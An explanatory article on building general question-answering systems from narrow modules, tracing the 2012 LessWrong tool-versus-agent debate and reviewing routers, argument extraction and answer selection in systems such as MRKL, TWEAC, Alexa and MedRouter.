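# Building a general question-answering system from narrow tools: routers, specialist modules and answer selection

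## The 2012 proposal and the parts of the system

A composite question-answering system answers many kinds of questions by combining programs that each answer only one kind. For instance, a route planner handles journeys and a calculator handles sums. A program called a router chooses which of these to use for each question, and another called a selector compares their answers and chooses which to show. The main alternative is a single general model that answers every question itself.

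A short proposal for building a general question-answering system from narrow tools appeared in 2012 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It was part of an argument over whether a very capable AI could be safe if it only gave advice. IBM's Watson, the computer that won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, already worked in a related way, and systems from 2025 and 2026 still use the same parts.

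### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between an AI that people use as a tool and one that acts as an agent.

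His example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one on a map. The user can follow the route, change the settings and ask again, or ignore the advice.

Karnofsky turned the example into two sets of instructions with the same first step. In both, the program calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user by stating what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would also score well on P. An agent instead carries out A. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the tool's second step wherever they can separate the two steps, which he thought was possible in most or all modern software. He also gave the example of Watson, which ran as an agent on *Jeopardy!* and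 spoke its answers, but could just as well display its best candidate answers with a score for each.

Karnofsky had used the route planner example a year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. In the emails that follow the transcript in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, he reduced the idea to two lines of code. The first applies a prediction function to a body of data and a hypothetical action, and the second prints the prediction. If the function were as good as the one humans use, and ran on better hardware with more data, he thought the result would seem to be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to handle intellectual tasks of every kind. The program he had in mind was therefore general, although his example was narrow, and people who later argued about "tool AI" did not always mean the same kind of program.

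Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered for the institute in 2012, addressed the general version. He treated the tool as a "planning Oracle", a single program that works out plans for whatever goal the user names and reports them, without acting on them or rewriting its own code. He pointed out that Google Maps has an easier job because it starts with a network of roads and a known distance or travel time for each stretch. Standard search methods can find a good path through such a network without trying every route, but a general planner starts without one. Yudkowsky listed four components that it would need and that Karnofsky had not explained: one to understand what the user wants, one to model the world, one to find good plans without checking them all, and one to explain the chosen plan. Each would have to work for every subject. He also thought such a system would be less safe than it sounded.

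The last component, which summarizes the plan, is difficult to build for general use. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong accepted that tools seem very effective for getting from one town to the next, but he judged that summarizing a general plan was nearly the whole problem. A designer can use the same display for every route, a line on a map with a time beside it, but no single display suits plans on every subject. A collection of narrow programs avoids part of this difficulty because the people who build each program also decide how to present its results.

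### The exchange in the comments

Vaniver, a commenter on Yudkowsky's reply, defended the narrow reading, in which a tool is a decision-support system for a domain small enough to understand, such as road routes or the placement of products on shelves. On this view, tools for corporate strategy would have to come later.

Another commenter, Viliam_Bur, objected that nobody was asking for a tool like Google Maps, which already exists. A general system would have to answer "any question", by which Viliam_Bur meant a wide range of question types, or say "I don't know", which would count as correct if the system really did not know. Viliam_Bur asked what algorithm could do this. Advocates of tool AI kept describing what it would not do, and Viliam_Bur expected the problems to appear as soon as somebody said what it would do.

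Vaniver's one-sentence answer describes the composite design, which consists of narrow AIs that are each good at particular questions, a tool that picks which of them to call, and a tool that picks which answers the user sees. Vaniver would also have liked an AI that wrote new tools, but thought that this would require general intelligence.

Readers' votes left the proposal at −2 points and the objection at 9. A third commenter replied that Karnofsky had meant his tool to be general, and that it made no sense to "propose" narrow AI when the world already had plenty of it. Vaniver responded that the path of development matters. One team might write a single piece of code that can solve any problem, or thousands of teams might write thousands of connected programs, each for some subset of problems, with people working in between. Vaniver thought the first path incredibly dangerous and incredibly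 hard, and expected the second to run into difficulty mainly where the teams tried to do too much.

This reply answers about half of Viliam_Bur's objection. It describes what the system does with a question and in what order, but doesn't explain how the two deciding programs would work or whether any number of narrow programs could together answer "any question".

### The parts, and one question passing through them

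The later literature has more settled names for the parts. A specialist module, or module, is a program or model that answers one narrow class of questions. Some sources call it a tool, an expert or an agent, though this use of "agent" is unrelated to Karnofsky's distinction. The router and the selector are Vaniver's two deciding tools. Many recent systems add a fallback model, a general language model (a neural network trained to predict text) that receives the questions no module fits. The 2012 comment has no such part, so the system it describes could only report that it had no answer to a question outside all its modules.

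Suppose someone in Leeds asks, "How long will it take me to drive to Bristol tomorrow morning?" The system has thirty-five modules, including a route planner, a calculator, a web search program and a weather forecaster. The router has to recognise that the question is about a car journey, although "how long" also appears in questions about cooking times and the lengths of rivers. It then calls the route planner, which needs a starting point, a destination and a departure time. Some part of the system must extract the destination and time from the question and get the starting point from another source, such as the location of the user's phone. The planner then returns an estimate of 3 hours 50 minutes.

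Suppose the router had also called two more modules as a precaution. The calculator divides 210 miles by the motorway speed limit of 70 miles an hour and returns 3 hours. The search program finds an old travel page that gives 3 hours 20 minutes. The selector now has three candidate answers, including the planner's. The calculator's arithmetic is correct, but its answer is poor because nobody drives from door to door at the speed limit. The selector therefore has to determine which module did the work the question called for, as well as check that each module did its own work properly. It may then show the planner's estimate alone, show two estimates side by side, or show nothing, which is called abstention, if it rates none of them as reliable.

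If the same person asks how to console a friend who has lost a job, none of the thirty-five modules can answer the question. The router should detect this and pass the question to the fallback model.

### Routing first or selecting afterwards

The example contains two orders of work. In the first, the system routes the question, calls one module and waits for its answer. The selector has a single candidate, so it decides only whether to show it. This takes little computation because only one module runs, but the system can't recover from a routing mistake. If the driving question goes to the calculator, the route planner never runs, so the selector can't choose its estimate.

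In the second order, the system calls many or all of the modules and then selects an answer. The router has little to do and can do little harm, but thirty-five modules may have to run for every question, and the selector must compare answers of very different kinds. A route planner and a search program may each attach a confidence score to an answer, meaning an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, but 0.8 from one may not mean the same as 0.8 from the other. As a compromise, the router can call the three or four most likely modules, and the selector can choose among their answers.

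Some systems merge the results instead of choosing among them. Yudkowsky mentioned in the same thread that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict how viewers would rate films, blended many different algorithms. Blending suits that task because an average of predicted ratings is still a rating. A general question-answering system usually has to choose, because its modules return results that can't be averaged, such as a travel time and a web page.

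### How the parts multiply

Whichever order the designers choose, a correct answer reaches the user only if three things go right. Some module must be able to produce it, the router must call such a module, and the selector must show what that module returns. The share of questions for which at least one module would return a correct answer is the system's coverage. This gives a basic formula:

*share answered correctly = coverage × chance that the router calls a module with the right answer × chance that the selector then shows it*

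The second and third factors are conditional. The router's rate counts only the questions that some module could answer, and the selector's rate counts only those where a right answer is among the candidates. When the rates are measured this way, the product is exact whether or not the three kinds of failure are independent. It can be wrong if someone takes the selector's rate from an easier set of questions.

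The following example uses illustrative figures for 1,000 questions, with 85% coverage, a router that succeeds 94% of the time and a selector that succeeds 90% of the time.

| Stage | Success rate | Questions still on course | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some module has the right answer | 85% | 850 | 150 |
| The router calls such a module | 94% | 799 | 51 |
| The selector shows its answer | 90% | 719 | 80 |

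The system answers about 72% of the questions correctly, although none of its three rates is below 85%. A perfect router would raise the total to 76.5%, and a perfect selector would raise it to 79.9%. With both perfect, the system would reach 85%, the limit set by coverage, because no module can answer the other 150 questions correctly. To go higher, the builders would have to improve the modules or add new ones.

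The formula also allows a comparison of the two orders of work. A system that calls every module has, in effect, a router with a 100% success rate, so its total is 85% multiplied by the selector's rate. The selector needs a rate of 84.6% to match the 72% above. If the extra candidates lower the selector's rate from 90% to 80%, the total falls to 68%, even though the system uses far more computing.

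A fallback model counts as one more module in this calculation. If it could answer 50 of the 150 uncovered questions, coverage would rise to 90% and the total to about 76%, provided that the other two rates stayed the same. They might not, because the router would also have to detect when no other module fits, and a router can be good at choosing between modules without being good at that.

The user may see a wrong answer or no answer to each of the 281 questions that fail, and the formula gives 72% either way. Viliam_Bur's test treats the two very differently, since it allows a system to answer "I don't know".

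The 85% accuracy that this system could reach with perfect choices is its perfect-choice bound. Papers on routing often call such a figure "oracle" accuracy, after an imaginary chooser that always picks correctly. In the 2012 debate, the word had a different meaning. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry, which credits the name to Nick Bostrom, describes a superintelligent system that only answers questions and cannot act in the world. Many writers also use the word for less powerful question-answering systems. A composite system that only outputs answers is an oracle in this looser sense, even if its router chooses badly.

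## Specialist modules and how a question is handed to them

Modules accept different kinds of input. A language model trained on tax law can take a question as the user typed it, but the route planner in the Bristol example needs its places and departure time in a fixed form. If another part of the system supplies the wrong places or time, the planner will return a precise answer for a different trip from the one the user asked about.

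### What a module takes in and gives back

Programmers call a program's inputs its arguments. A module's developers list its arguments in a schema, which gives each argument's name, its type (such as a number, a date or a place) and whether it is required or optional. A route planner's schema might have three required arguments and an optional one for avoiding toll roads. A module that works on text may have a single argument, the question itself.

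A module returns an answer, an error message or a refusal, and some modules attach a confidence score to their answers. The score adds little to a calculator's answer, because a calculator gets every sum it receives right. It is more useful for a language model, which can be wrong about any question and whose wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones.

A system can also refuse before any module runs. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models use tools in Chinese, divides the handover into three decisions. The first is whether the query needs a tool, and the second is whether a given tool provides what the user asked for. If both answers are yes, a function with possible results Θ ∪ {⊥} makes the third decision. Θ is the set of all argument lists that the tool's schema allows, and ⊥ means that the query lacks a required piece of information. If someone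 asks only "How long is the drive?", the function should return ⊥, and the system should ask where the person is going. Checking the call against the schema wouldn't catch an invented destination, because the schema accepts any town.

### The main kinds of module

A calculator takes numbers and operations and returns a number. Like currency converters and route planners, it follows a fixed procedure. Given the right arguments, the answers from these tools are as accurate as their data. A logic solver is a similar tool that takes a set of conditions and finds the combinations of true and false statements that satisfy them all.

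*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with the solver Z3 to apply content-moderation policies. One policy treats a message as disruptive if it addresses a group, if a trait such as nationality or race defines that group, and if the message contains bias, violence or genocide. The language model judges whether each clause is true of a message, and Z3 works out what the policy implies. For some policies, GPT-5 on its own listed less than 1% of the valid combinations of clauses that Z3 could list. The solver helped much less when the task was only to classify a message, and its advantage shrank further with stronger models.

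A database module takes a query, either in a formal language such as SQL or as values for a fixed set of fields, and returns the matching records. It can supply facts that change daily or that a company keeps private. A query that names a nonexistent column produces an error, but a query with the wrong year produces a normal-looking answer about that year.

A document reader takes the question in ordinary words, so handing it over is easy. The module searches a collection of texts for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. It can also return the passages so that the user can check them. Errors occur later, inside the module, where the search may miss the best passage or find an outdated one, like the old travel page in the driving example, and the model may misread what it receives.

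A small language model trained on one field, such as tax law or chemistry, also takes plain words and returns text. It costs less to run than a large general model. But it will usually write a fluent answer even to a question outside its field, so the router can't rely on it to refuse such questions.

### AI21's MRKL design

In May 2022 AI21 Labs, a company that develops language models, published a design that combined several of these kinds of module. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes an extendable set of modules, called experts, and a router that sends each input to the module best able to respond. That module's output goes to the user or to another module. The modules may be neural networks, including a large general model, or conventional programs such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database call. MRKL, pronounced "miracle", stands for Modular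 Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. AI21 built a version called Jurassic-X, which a few partners were trying out at the time.

The design was a response to weaknesses in the language models of the time, which had no access to current or private information and failed at arithmetic with long numbers. Developers could fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of one task), but it then lost some of its versatility. Training one model on a hundred or more tasks together avoided this loss, but adding another task meant training on the whole set again, because a network trained only on the new task tends to forget the old ones.

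Karpas and colleagues claimed six benefits over such a multi-task model. Questions that fit no specialist go to the general model, which they called a safe fallback. Developers can easily add a module without harming the others. The system can give a reason for an answer by naming the module that produced it. It can use up-to-date information and also private databases. It can answer compound questions by sending the parts to different modules.

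These were arguments for the design, not measured results. The paper's experiments cover only one module, a calculator, and the researchers left the choice among modules for separate discussion. Their point about reasons also needs a qualification, because a user who learns that a calculator produced a number can judge the answer only if the system also shows the calculation it received.

### Turning a sentence into a sum

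A neural module can take a whole sentence as input, but a calculator needs numbers and an operation. Finding these in the sentence is called argument extraction, which Karpas and colleagues illustrated with phrases such as "I lost one ball".

Suppose a child asks, "I had a dozen balls and I lost one ball. How many do I have now?" The extractor has to convert "a dozen" to 12 and "one" to 1, and choose subtraction based on the fact that losing something leaves a person with less of it. It can then write 12 − 1, and the calculator returns 11. "I dropped one ball" may call for the same subtraction, but the child could have picked the ball up again.

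If the extractor wrongly writes 12 + 1, the calculator correctly returns 13. It cannot detect the mistake because it never receives the original sentence. Similarly, even a perfect route planner will give the wrong route if it receives Bristol, Tennessee, as the destination when the user meant another Bristol.

Such a question counts as covered because a module could have answered it, and the router may have chosen that module. To account for these failures, the formula for a composite system's accuracy needs a fourth factor, the probability that the module receives the right arguments.

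### The calculator experiments

AI21 measured how often a language model gives a calculator the right arguments for simple arithmetic. The model had 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. The researchers kept these fixed and trained only 10 prompt tokens, which are extra inputs placed before each question. The model wrote out the calculation and the calculator solved it, so every wrong answer came from a wrong number or operation.

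In the first experiment, the model was trained on 40 one-digit additions, all in the form "How much is x plus y?" It then scored 100% on additions of up to nine digits. With the same training on multiplication, it scored 98% at six digits and 100% at every other length. The researchers compared this with published results for GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had no calculator. GPT-3 scored 100% on addition with two digits, 80.4% with three, 25.5% with four and 9.3% with five, even though it saw examples of the same length as each question. The two models had different jobs, since GPT-3 had to add the numbers while AI21's model only had to copy them into a calculator call, and the benefit of the design is that the language model can do this easier job.

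Writing the numbers in words caused more trouble. A model trained on digits got only 15.6% of questions such as "twenty seven plus thirteen" right. A model trained on words got 98.7% right on digits and 98.8% on words. The researchers noted that the model divides digits and number words into different units of text. A developer who trained and tested only on digits would have seen a perfect score and missed the problem.

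Transfer between operations was also uneven. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with training operations on the left and test operations along the top.

| Trained on | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 47.7 |
| Subtraction | 98.7 | 99.7 | 76.3 | 18.3 |
| Multiplication | 48.3 | 81.7 | 99.3 | 26.0 |
| Division | 78.7 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 99.3 |

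Training on addition carried over well to multiplication, but the reverse transfer was poor. The 48.3% result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. No other operation prepared the model well for division. Models trained on single operations could often handle two. They scored 100% on sums of three numbers, but 1% on adding one number to the product of two others.

Showing the model ten worked examples, without any training, was less reliable than tuning prompt tokens. On additions of nine-digit numbers written in words, the model scored 98% with tuned prompt tokens and 0% with ten examples. Karpas and colleagues concluded that developers should train extraction separately for each module and test it rigorously.

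### How reliably language models fill in arguments now

Many systems now use a general language model for extraction. In function calling, the developer gives the model the schemas of the available modules, and the model writes a call that ordinary software can run. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, found that the best models excelled at calls for a single request, while memory and long tasks remained difficult.

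Models score lower on benchmarks with more complicated arguments. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, tested argument extraction alone by telling each model which tool to call. Their benchmark, ParamBench, uses the interfaces of 81 cloud-networking tools. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and two other leading models filled in 29% to 41% of its test calls exactly. On xLAM, an easier set of calls, the same models managed 78% to 85%. Under exact matching, one wrong field fails the whole call. On a measure that gives credit for each correct field, the models scored 66 to 81 out of 100 on ParamBench.

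In one of the hardest ParamBench questions, a user wants to see how a database performed from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The tool takes times in UTC, so the period starts at 19:00 on the previous day. The model also has to find the database's identifier in the output of an earlier call and translate the user's description of the measurements into the tool's names for them. Yu and colleagues identified three general sources of difficulty: arguments nested several layers deep, arguments that are required only when another has a certain value, and values that must come from earlier calls.

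Time caused many errors in PluginEval as well. Xu and colleagues gave five leading models 2,500 queries that needed a tool, and the models got the arguments wrong on 17% to 21% of them. Time errors affected 8% to 10% of the queries, more than either missing arguments or other wrong values. Another language model marked the answers, and human reviewers who checked a sample confirmed 88% to 93% of the argument errors it reported. The driving question carries the same risk, since "tomorrow morning" depends on today's date and on a choice of hour.

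Those percentages include queries on which a model never called the tools it needed. When it did call them, the arguments were wrong 21% to 28% of the time. The earlier example system, with 85% coverage, a 94% router and a 90% selector, answers about 72% of questions correctly. If the router's figure covers only the choice of module, and argument extraction succeeds 79% of the time, that falls to about 57%.

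The loss depends heavily on how hard the questions are, however. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of easy queries from 40% to 60%, argument errors fell to 10% to 14% of the queries where the models had chosen the right tools. On hard queries, which need at least two steps of inference, the models succeeded only 3% to 11% of the time, counting both missed tools and wrong arguments as failures.

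Ordinary software checks catch few of the remaining errors. When Yu and colleagues audited seven leading models, only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema. The rest contained values that the schema allowed but that were wrong. Developers can force a model to write calls in a valid format, but *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this didn't improve accuracy for models that already wrote valid calls. For one model that often wrote malformed calls, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5.

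*CASCADE* (2026) tests a biology tool on 35 queries. A small language model sometimes left out the name of a required gene network, which would make the server reject the call. For "What does MYC do?", a question about a gene, the model chose a cancer network when the question implied the default network for a cell type. The server would accept that call, so the user could receive results from the wrong network without seeing an error. A larger model made neither error.

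The tool's programming language matters too, at least for small models. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that Falcon3, with 7 billion parameters, was 93% accurate on single calls to Python tools, 58% on Java tools and 42% on JavaScript tools. Passing values between several tools adds further errors. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), models most often failed by using values they had not yet obtained, and rarely called functions that did not exist. *TerraBench* (2026), which tests models on Earth-science data, found wrong argument values at rates of 69.5% to 96.8%, depending on the model.

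A model may also guess a missing argument when it should ask for it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentAbstain* with pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, such as a missing argument, that made one of them unsafe or impossible to complete properly. To pass a pair, a model had to complete the sound task and either decline the flawed one or ask for clarification. The best of 17 models passed 59.5% of the pairs across eight kinds of flaw. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at declining or asking when necessary, so better extraction of arguments from complete questions may not stop a model from guessing missing ones.

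Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate whether each argument value is correct before the module runs. The classifier uses a language model's internal activity just before the model writes the value. It scored 0.986 on a scale where 1 means it ranks every correct value above every incorrect one, and 0.5 is chance. On a different benchmark, its score fell to 0.77 for one model, and a similar classifier for another model scored 0.71. A system could use the classifier's estimates to decide when to ask the user for help, but its builders would have to train a new classifier for each field.

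### What adding a module costs

Karpas and colleagues argued that the system takes little work to extend because its modules are independent. Adding a module does not change the code or training of the others, and only the router needs retraining, which they considered a fairly light task.

This protects the old modules, but the system may still become less accurate on old questions. Suppose a team adds a train timetable to the system with the route planner. "How long will it take me to get to Bristol?" used to go to the route planner and may now go to the timetable, even if the user meant to drive. The team therefore has to retest old questions, especially those that could plausibly go to either of two modules.

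If a general language model acts as the router, the team can often add a module without retraining by writing a description and a schema, although a longer list of modules makes the choice harder. The description has to include rules that the schema leaves out. In the cloud tools that Yu and colleagues studied, the rules about when one argument requires another were rarely machine-readable, so the model had to infer them from written descriptions.

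Training can still improve difficult calls. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five open models separately for each of seven benchmarks, and the average share of exactly correct calls rose from 19.7% to 51.6%. It reached 59.6% when the models also trained on their own calls that the classifier rated reliable. An 8-billion-parameter model that used both this training and the classifier's ratings of candidate calls beat all four leading models on three benchmarks. On ParamBench it reached 33.1%, below GPT-5.4's best score of 41.3%.

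The training used between 150 and 500 labelled examples for each benchmark. These labels take a lot of work because someone who knows the tool has to write and check each one field by field. A team that wants the same reliability from a new module has to repeat that work, though it doesn't have to change the existing modules.

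## Routers trained on example questions

A router has to predict, before any module runs, which one will handle a question well. One way to build a router is to ask each module's developers for questions their module can answer, then match new questions to these examples. Nobody has to write rules about when to call each module or explain how it works.

*TWEAC* (Geigle, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) compares two routers of this kind. One looks up examples similar to the new question, and the other is a neural network trained on the examples. Both rank all the modules, so a system can call the top one or the top few.

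### Adding up similar examples

The similarity router compares a new question with every stored example and keeps the 50 most similar. It scores each module as follows:

*module's score = total similarity of its examples among the nearest 50 ÷ number of examples it supplied*

Suppose someone asks, "How long will it take me to get to Bristol?" This illustration uses only the five nearest examples to keep the sums short.

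| Module | Examples supplied | Similarities among the nearest five | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | 100 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.024 |
| Train timetable | 40 | 0.8, 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.035 |
| Weather forecaster | 60 | none | 0 | 0 |

The route planner has the closest match and the higher total, but the timetable ranks first. Dividing by the number of examples corrects for the planner's larger set, which gave it more chances of a close match. The correction can go too far when a set is tiny. A module with five examples would score 0.13 from a single match of 0.65, and would rank above both.

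Geigle and colleagues tried two measures of similarity. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The other measure uses a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words. With either measure, developers can add a module just by storing its example questions.

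### One output per module

The trained router, TWEAC, is a language model with a small network, called a head, for each module. Each head outputs a score between 0 and 1 that indicates whether its module can answer the question. The scores do not have to add up to a fixed total, so two overlapping modules can both score highly.

During training, each example is positive for the module that supplied it and negative for all the others. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for module *i* is:

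*Lᵢ = −[wᵢ yᵢ log hᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − hᵢ)]*

Here *hᵢ* is the head's output, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the example came from module *i* and 0 otherwise. The weight *wᵢ* is the number of examples from all the other modules divided by the number from module *i*.

If ten modules supply 100 examples each, every head trains on 100 positive examples and 900 negative ones. Without the weight, a head could achieve a fairly low loss by giving every question a score of 0.1, the best constant output, because nine-tenths of the examples belong to other modules. Here the weight is 9, so the 100 positive examples count as much as the 900 negative ones, and the best constant output rises to 0.5. A head then has to distinguish its own module's questions from the rest to reduce its loss further.

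The weight also makes the outputs too high to read as probabilities. In the same example, a perfectly trained head would output 0.5 for a question with a 10% chance of belonging to its module. This does not affect the ranking when all the modules have equal weights, but it matters to a developer setting a cut-off.

### From ten question types to 200 forums

The first test used ten types of question, including weather requests, film listings, yes-or-no questions and claims to fact-check. With 64 examples per type, all three versions of TWEAC chose the right type more than 80% of the time. The best version's accuracy rose from 85.7% with 64 examples per type to 93.7% with 1,024. Over the same range, the sentence encoder's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 84.4% and BM25's from 60.6% to 73.9%. Very specialised types, such as weather and film listings, needed few examples, while broad ones needed more.

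Geigle and colleagues then tested TWEAC on the titles of posts from online forums, with each forum standing for one module. The best version scored 86.5% with ten forums from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but 62.9% with 171. On Reddit, which has forums on many subjects, its score fell from 83.5% with ten forums to 52.3% with 200. Choosing at random among 200 forums would score 0.5%.

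In many of its errors, the router confused forums on nearly the same subject, such as Reddit's "recipes" and "food", or StackExchange's forums for English and for learners of English. The researchers gave three expert annotators 50 of the router's errors from each site and asked them to choose between the true forum and the router's choice. The annotators picked the true forum 43% of the time for Reddit and 55% for StackExchange, no better than chance. Accuracy therefore fell partly because the test accepts only one forum even when two are suitable.

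Running time grew much more slowly than the number of modules because the large language model reads the question only once for all of them. It doubled between 10 and 1,000 heads and was six times as long with 5,000.

Adding modules to TWEAC takes more work than adding them to the similarity router. Karpas and colleagues had expected retraining the router to be a fairly light task, and Geigle and colleagues tested a way to do it with little training. They used 1,024 examples from the new module and about the same number spread across all the old ones, so the amount of training stayed roughly constant as the system grew. A router extended this way from nine question types to ten was 88.6% accurate, compared with 91.0% for one trained on all ten from the start. The losses built up over repeated additions. A router that grew from 10 Reddit forums to 100, one at a time, ended at 44.1%, while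 one trained on all 100 together scored 51.5%. Geigle and colleagues suggested retraining the whole router from time to time.

### Recognising a source and getting an answer

In these tests, each dataset or forum stood in for a working module, and the router scored a point when it identified which one a question came from. This let the researchers study routing separately from the modules' mistakes, but the 94% is therefore not the router's success rate in the formula for a composite system, which depends on the modules' answers being right. A router could send every reading question to a reading module that gets half of them wrong and still get full marks on this test.

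The datasets may also be easier to tell apart than real users' questions. Forum titles such as "Best browser for web application" differ in style from "What will the weather be in Tontitown", so a router may sort questions by the style of their dataset as well as by the kind of help the person needs. The forum tests, however, can understate a router's accuracy, because they mark it wrong for choosing a second forum that could have answered just as well.

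### Alexa's shortlists

Amazon had already faced the problem of overlapping modules with its voice assistant, Alexa, whose modules are called skills. *Efficient Large-Scale Domain Classification with Personalized Attention* (2018) reported over 25,000 skills, including over 50 for recipes, with more than 100 new ones added each week. One stopgap was to make people name the skill, as in "Ask ALLRECIPES, how can I bake an apple pie?"

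*A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a router that would let people make requests without naming the skill they want. A fast network first uses only the words and letters of the request to list the five most likely skills. A second network then compares these five using information that would take too long to gather for every skill, including how each skill interprets the request, whether the person has used it recently, and how popular it is.

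For "play michael jackson", the shortlist might rank a classical music skill first, a pop music skill second and a video skill third. The pop skill moves to first because it detects the singer's name and the person uses it often. The classical skill drops to last because it detects no singer's name in the request and the person has never used it.

With 20 carefully separated skills, the first stage alone chose the right one 95.6% of the time. With 1,500 skills, its first choice was right 81.5% of the time, but its top five included the right skill 95.9% of the time. The second stage raised the accuracy of the final choice to 93.8%, close to the limit set by the shortlist. A router that cannot reliably pick one module from many may therefore still narrow them down well enough for a slower program to choose.

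The labels in this test also recorded which skill each request was originally addressed to. The researchers took requests in which people had named a skill, such as "Ask TAXI to get me a ride", removed the name, and had the router predict it. Another taxi skill might have handled the request equally well, but choosing it counted as an error.

### Learning from which modules answered correctly

Developers can instead label each training question with the modules that answer it correctly. To find these modules, they run them all on every question and check the answers. A question may have several labels or none.

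Similarity routing can use such labels with little change. One router tested in *EvolveRouter* (2026) finds the five most similar training questions and calls the module that scored best on them. A router that must choose a single module also needs a rule for ties. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) uses one when choosing between a plain language model and an agent that works in several steps. If only one of them answers a training question correctly, the question is labelled with that one. If both are correct, the label is the faster one, and if both are wrong, it is the agent, which has a better chance of recovering from a mistake.

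*MedRouter* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for ties by letting the router call several modules at once. It has six language models trained for medicine, three of which can also read images. The router gives each specialist a score between 0 and 1 and calls every one that scores at least 0.5. If none does, it calls the one with the highest score. A separate general model, the generator, then reads the question and the specialists' responses and writes the final answer.

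Training has two stages, both of which change only the router. In the first, the router learns to predict which specialists will answer each question correctly. Producing the labels took a lot of work because the specialists had to answer about 56,000 training questions. The text-only models skipped questions with images, which left roughly 260,000 answers to check.

The second stage rewards the router for the effect of its choices on the final answer. Cao and colleagues introduced it because a specialist can be wrong and still help. In one of their examples, a specialist correctly named the bacterium behind a case of meningitis but described its shape wrongly, so it chose the wrong option. The generator used the name and answered correctly, although all three specialists the router had called were wrong.

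During this stage the router tries different sets of specialists, and the generator answers each question both with and without their responses. The reward is:

*reward = C(with specialists) − ½ C(without specialists)*

*C* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is 1 if the specialists turn a wrong answer into a right one, 0.5 if the answer is right either way, 0 if it is wrong either way, and −0.5 if they make a right answer wrong. For any one question, the second term is the same whichever specialists the router calls, so it does not change which choice is best. It can only make training steadier, by isolating the specialists' contribution to the result. Average accuracy was 45.9% with the full reward and 44.7% when the researchers rewarded only correct final answers.

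Cao and colleagues tested the system on eight sets of medical questions, with 19,034 questions in all. The table shows average accuracy across the eight sets.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always the best single specialist | 42.5 |
| Specialist with most correct answers on the 50 most similar training questions | 42.5 |
| Best of the other routers tested | 42.6 |
| Best specialist for each set of questions | 43.6 |
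| MedRouter after the first stage only | 43.6 |
| MedRouter, with two different generators | 45.9 and 46.1 |
| Perfect choice of specialist for each question | 64.3 |

The paper's headline figure of 8% is a relative gain over the best other router, or about 3.5 percentage points. That router did almost no better than a system that always calls the same specialist, which shows how hard it is to predict competence. Part of MedRouter's advantage comes from its generator. A router with the same network and the same kind of labels, but no generator, scored 40.9%.

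MedRouter also remains 18 points below the perfect-choice bound. Probably no router could close the whole gap, because the bound counts lucky guesses as correct. On a question with ten options, as in one of the eight sets, at least one of six models guessing at random would be right 47% of the time, and nothing in the question would show which one. MedRouter could in principle exceed the bound, though, because its generator can write an answer that no specialist gave. The generator was right on 332 questions that every specialist got wrong.

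### How many specialists to call

*SOLVE-Med* (Di Marino, Dioguardi and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off between calling too few modules and too many. It used ten small language models, each trained on one area of medicine, such as cardiology or mental health, and a larger model that merged their replies. The questions came from Italian medical forums.

They compared rules that always call the two or three highest-scoring specialists with rules that call every specialist scoring above a cut-off. In the table, recall is the share of questions for which the router called the specialist matching the forum's category, and precision is the share of calls that went to that specialist.

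| Rule | Average number called | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 2.00 | 80.4 | 40.2 |
| Top three | 3.00 | 88.7 | 29.6 |
| Score above 0.15 | 1.53 | 82.9 | 57.0 |
| Score above 0.10 | 2.28 | 89.0 | 41.6 |

The cut-offs did better than the top-two rule. A cut-off of 0.15 found the matching specialist slightly more often, with about a quarter fewer calls, because the router can call one specialist when a question is clear and more when it is doubtful. Both cut-offs are far below MedRouter's 0.5 because Di Marino and colleagues chose them to favour recall and relied on the merging model to discard irrelevant replies.

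Here too, the labels record where each question came from, and each question has only one forum category. A question about chest pain during panic attacks might be filed under cardiology, and calling the mental health specialist would then count as a mistake. This partly explains the low precision figures, since a router that calls two specialists for every question cannot exceed 50% precision.

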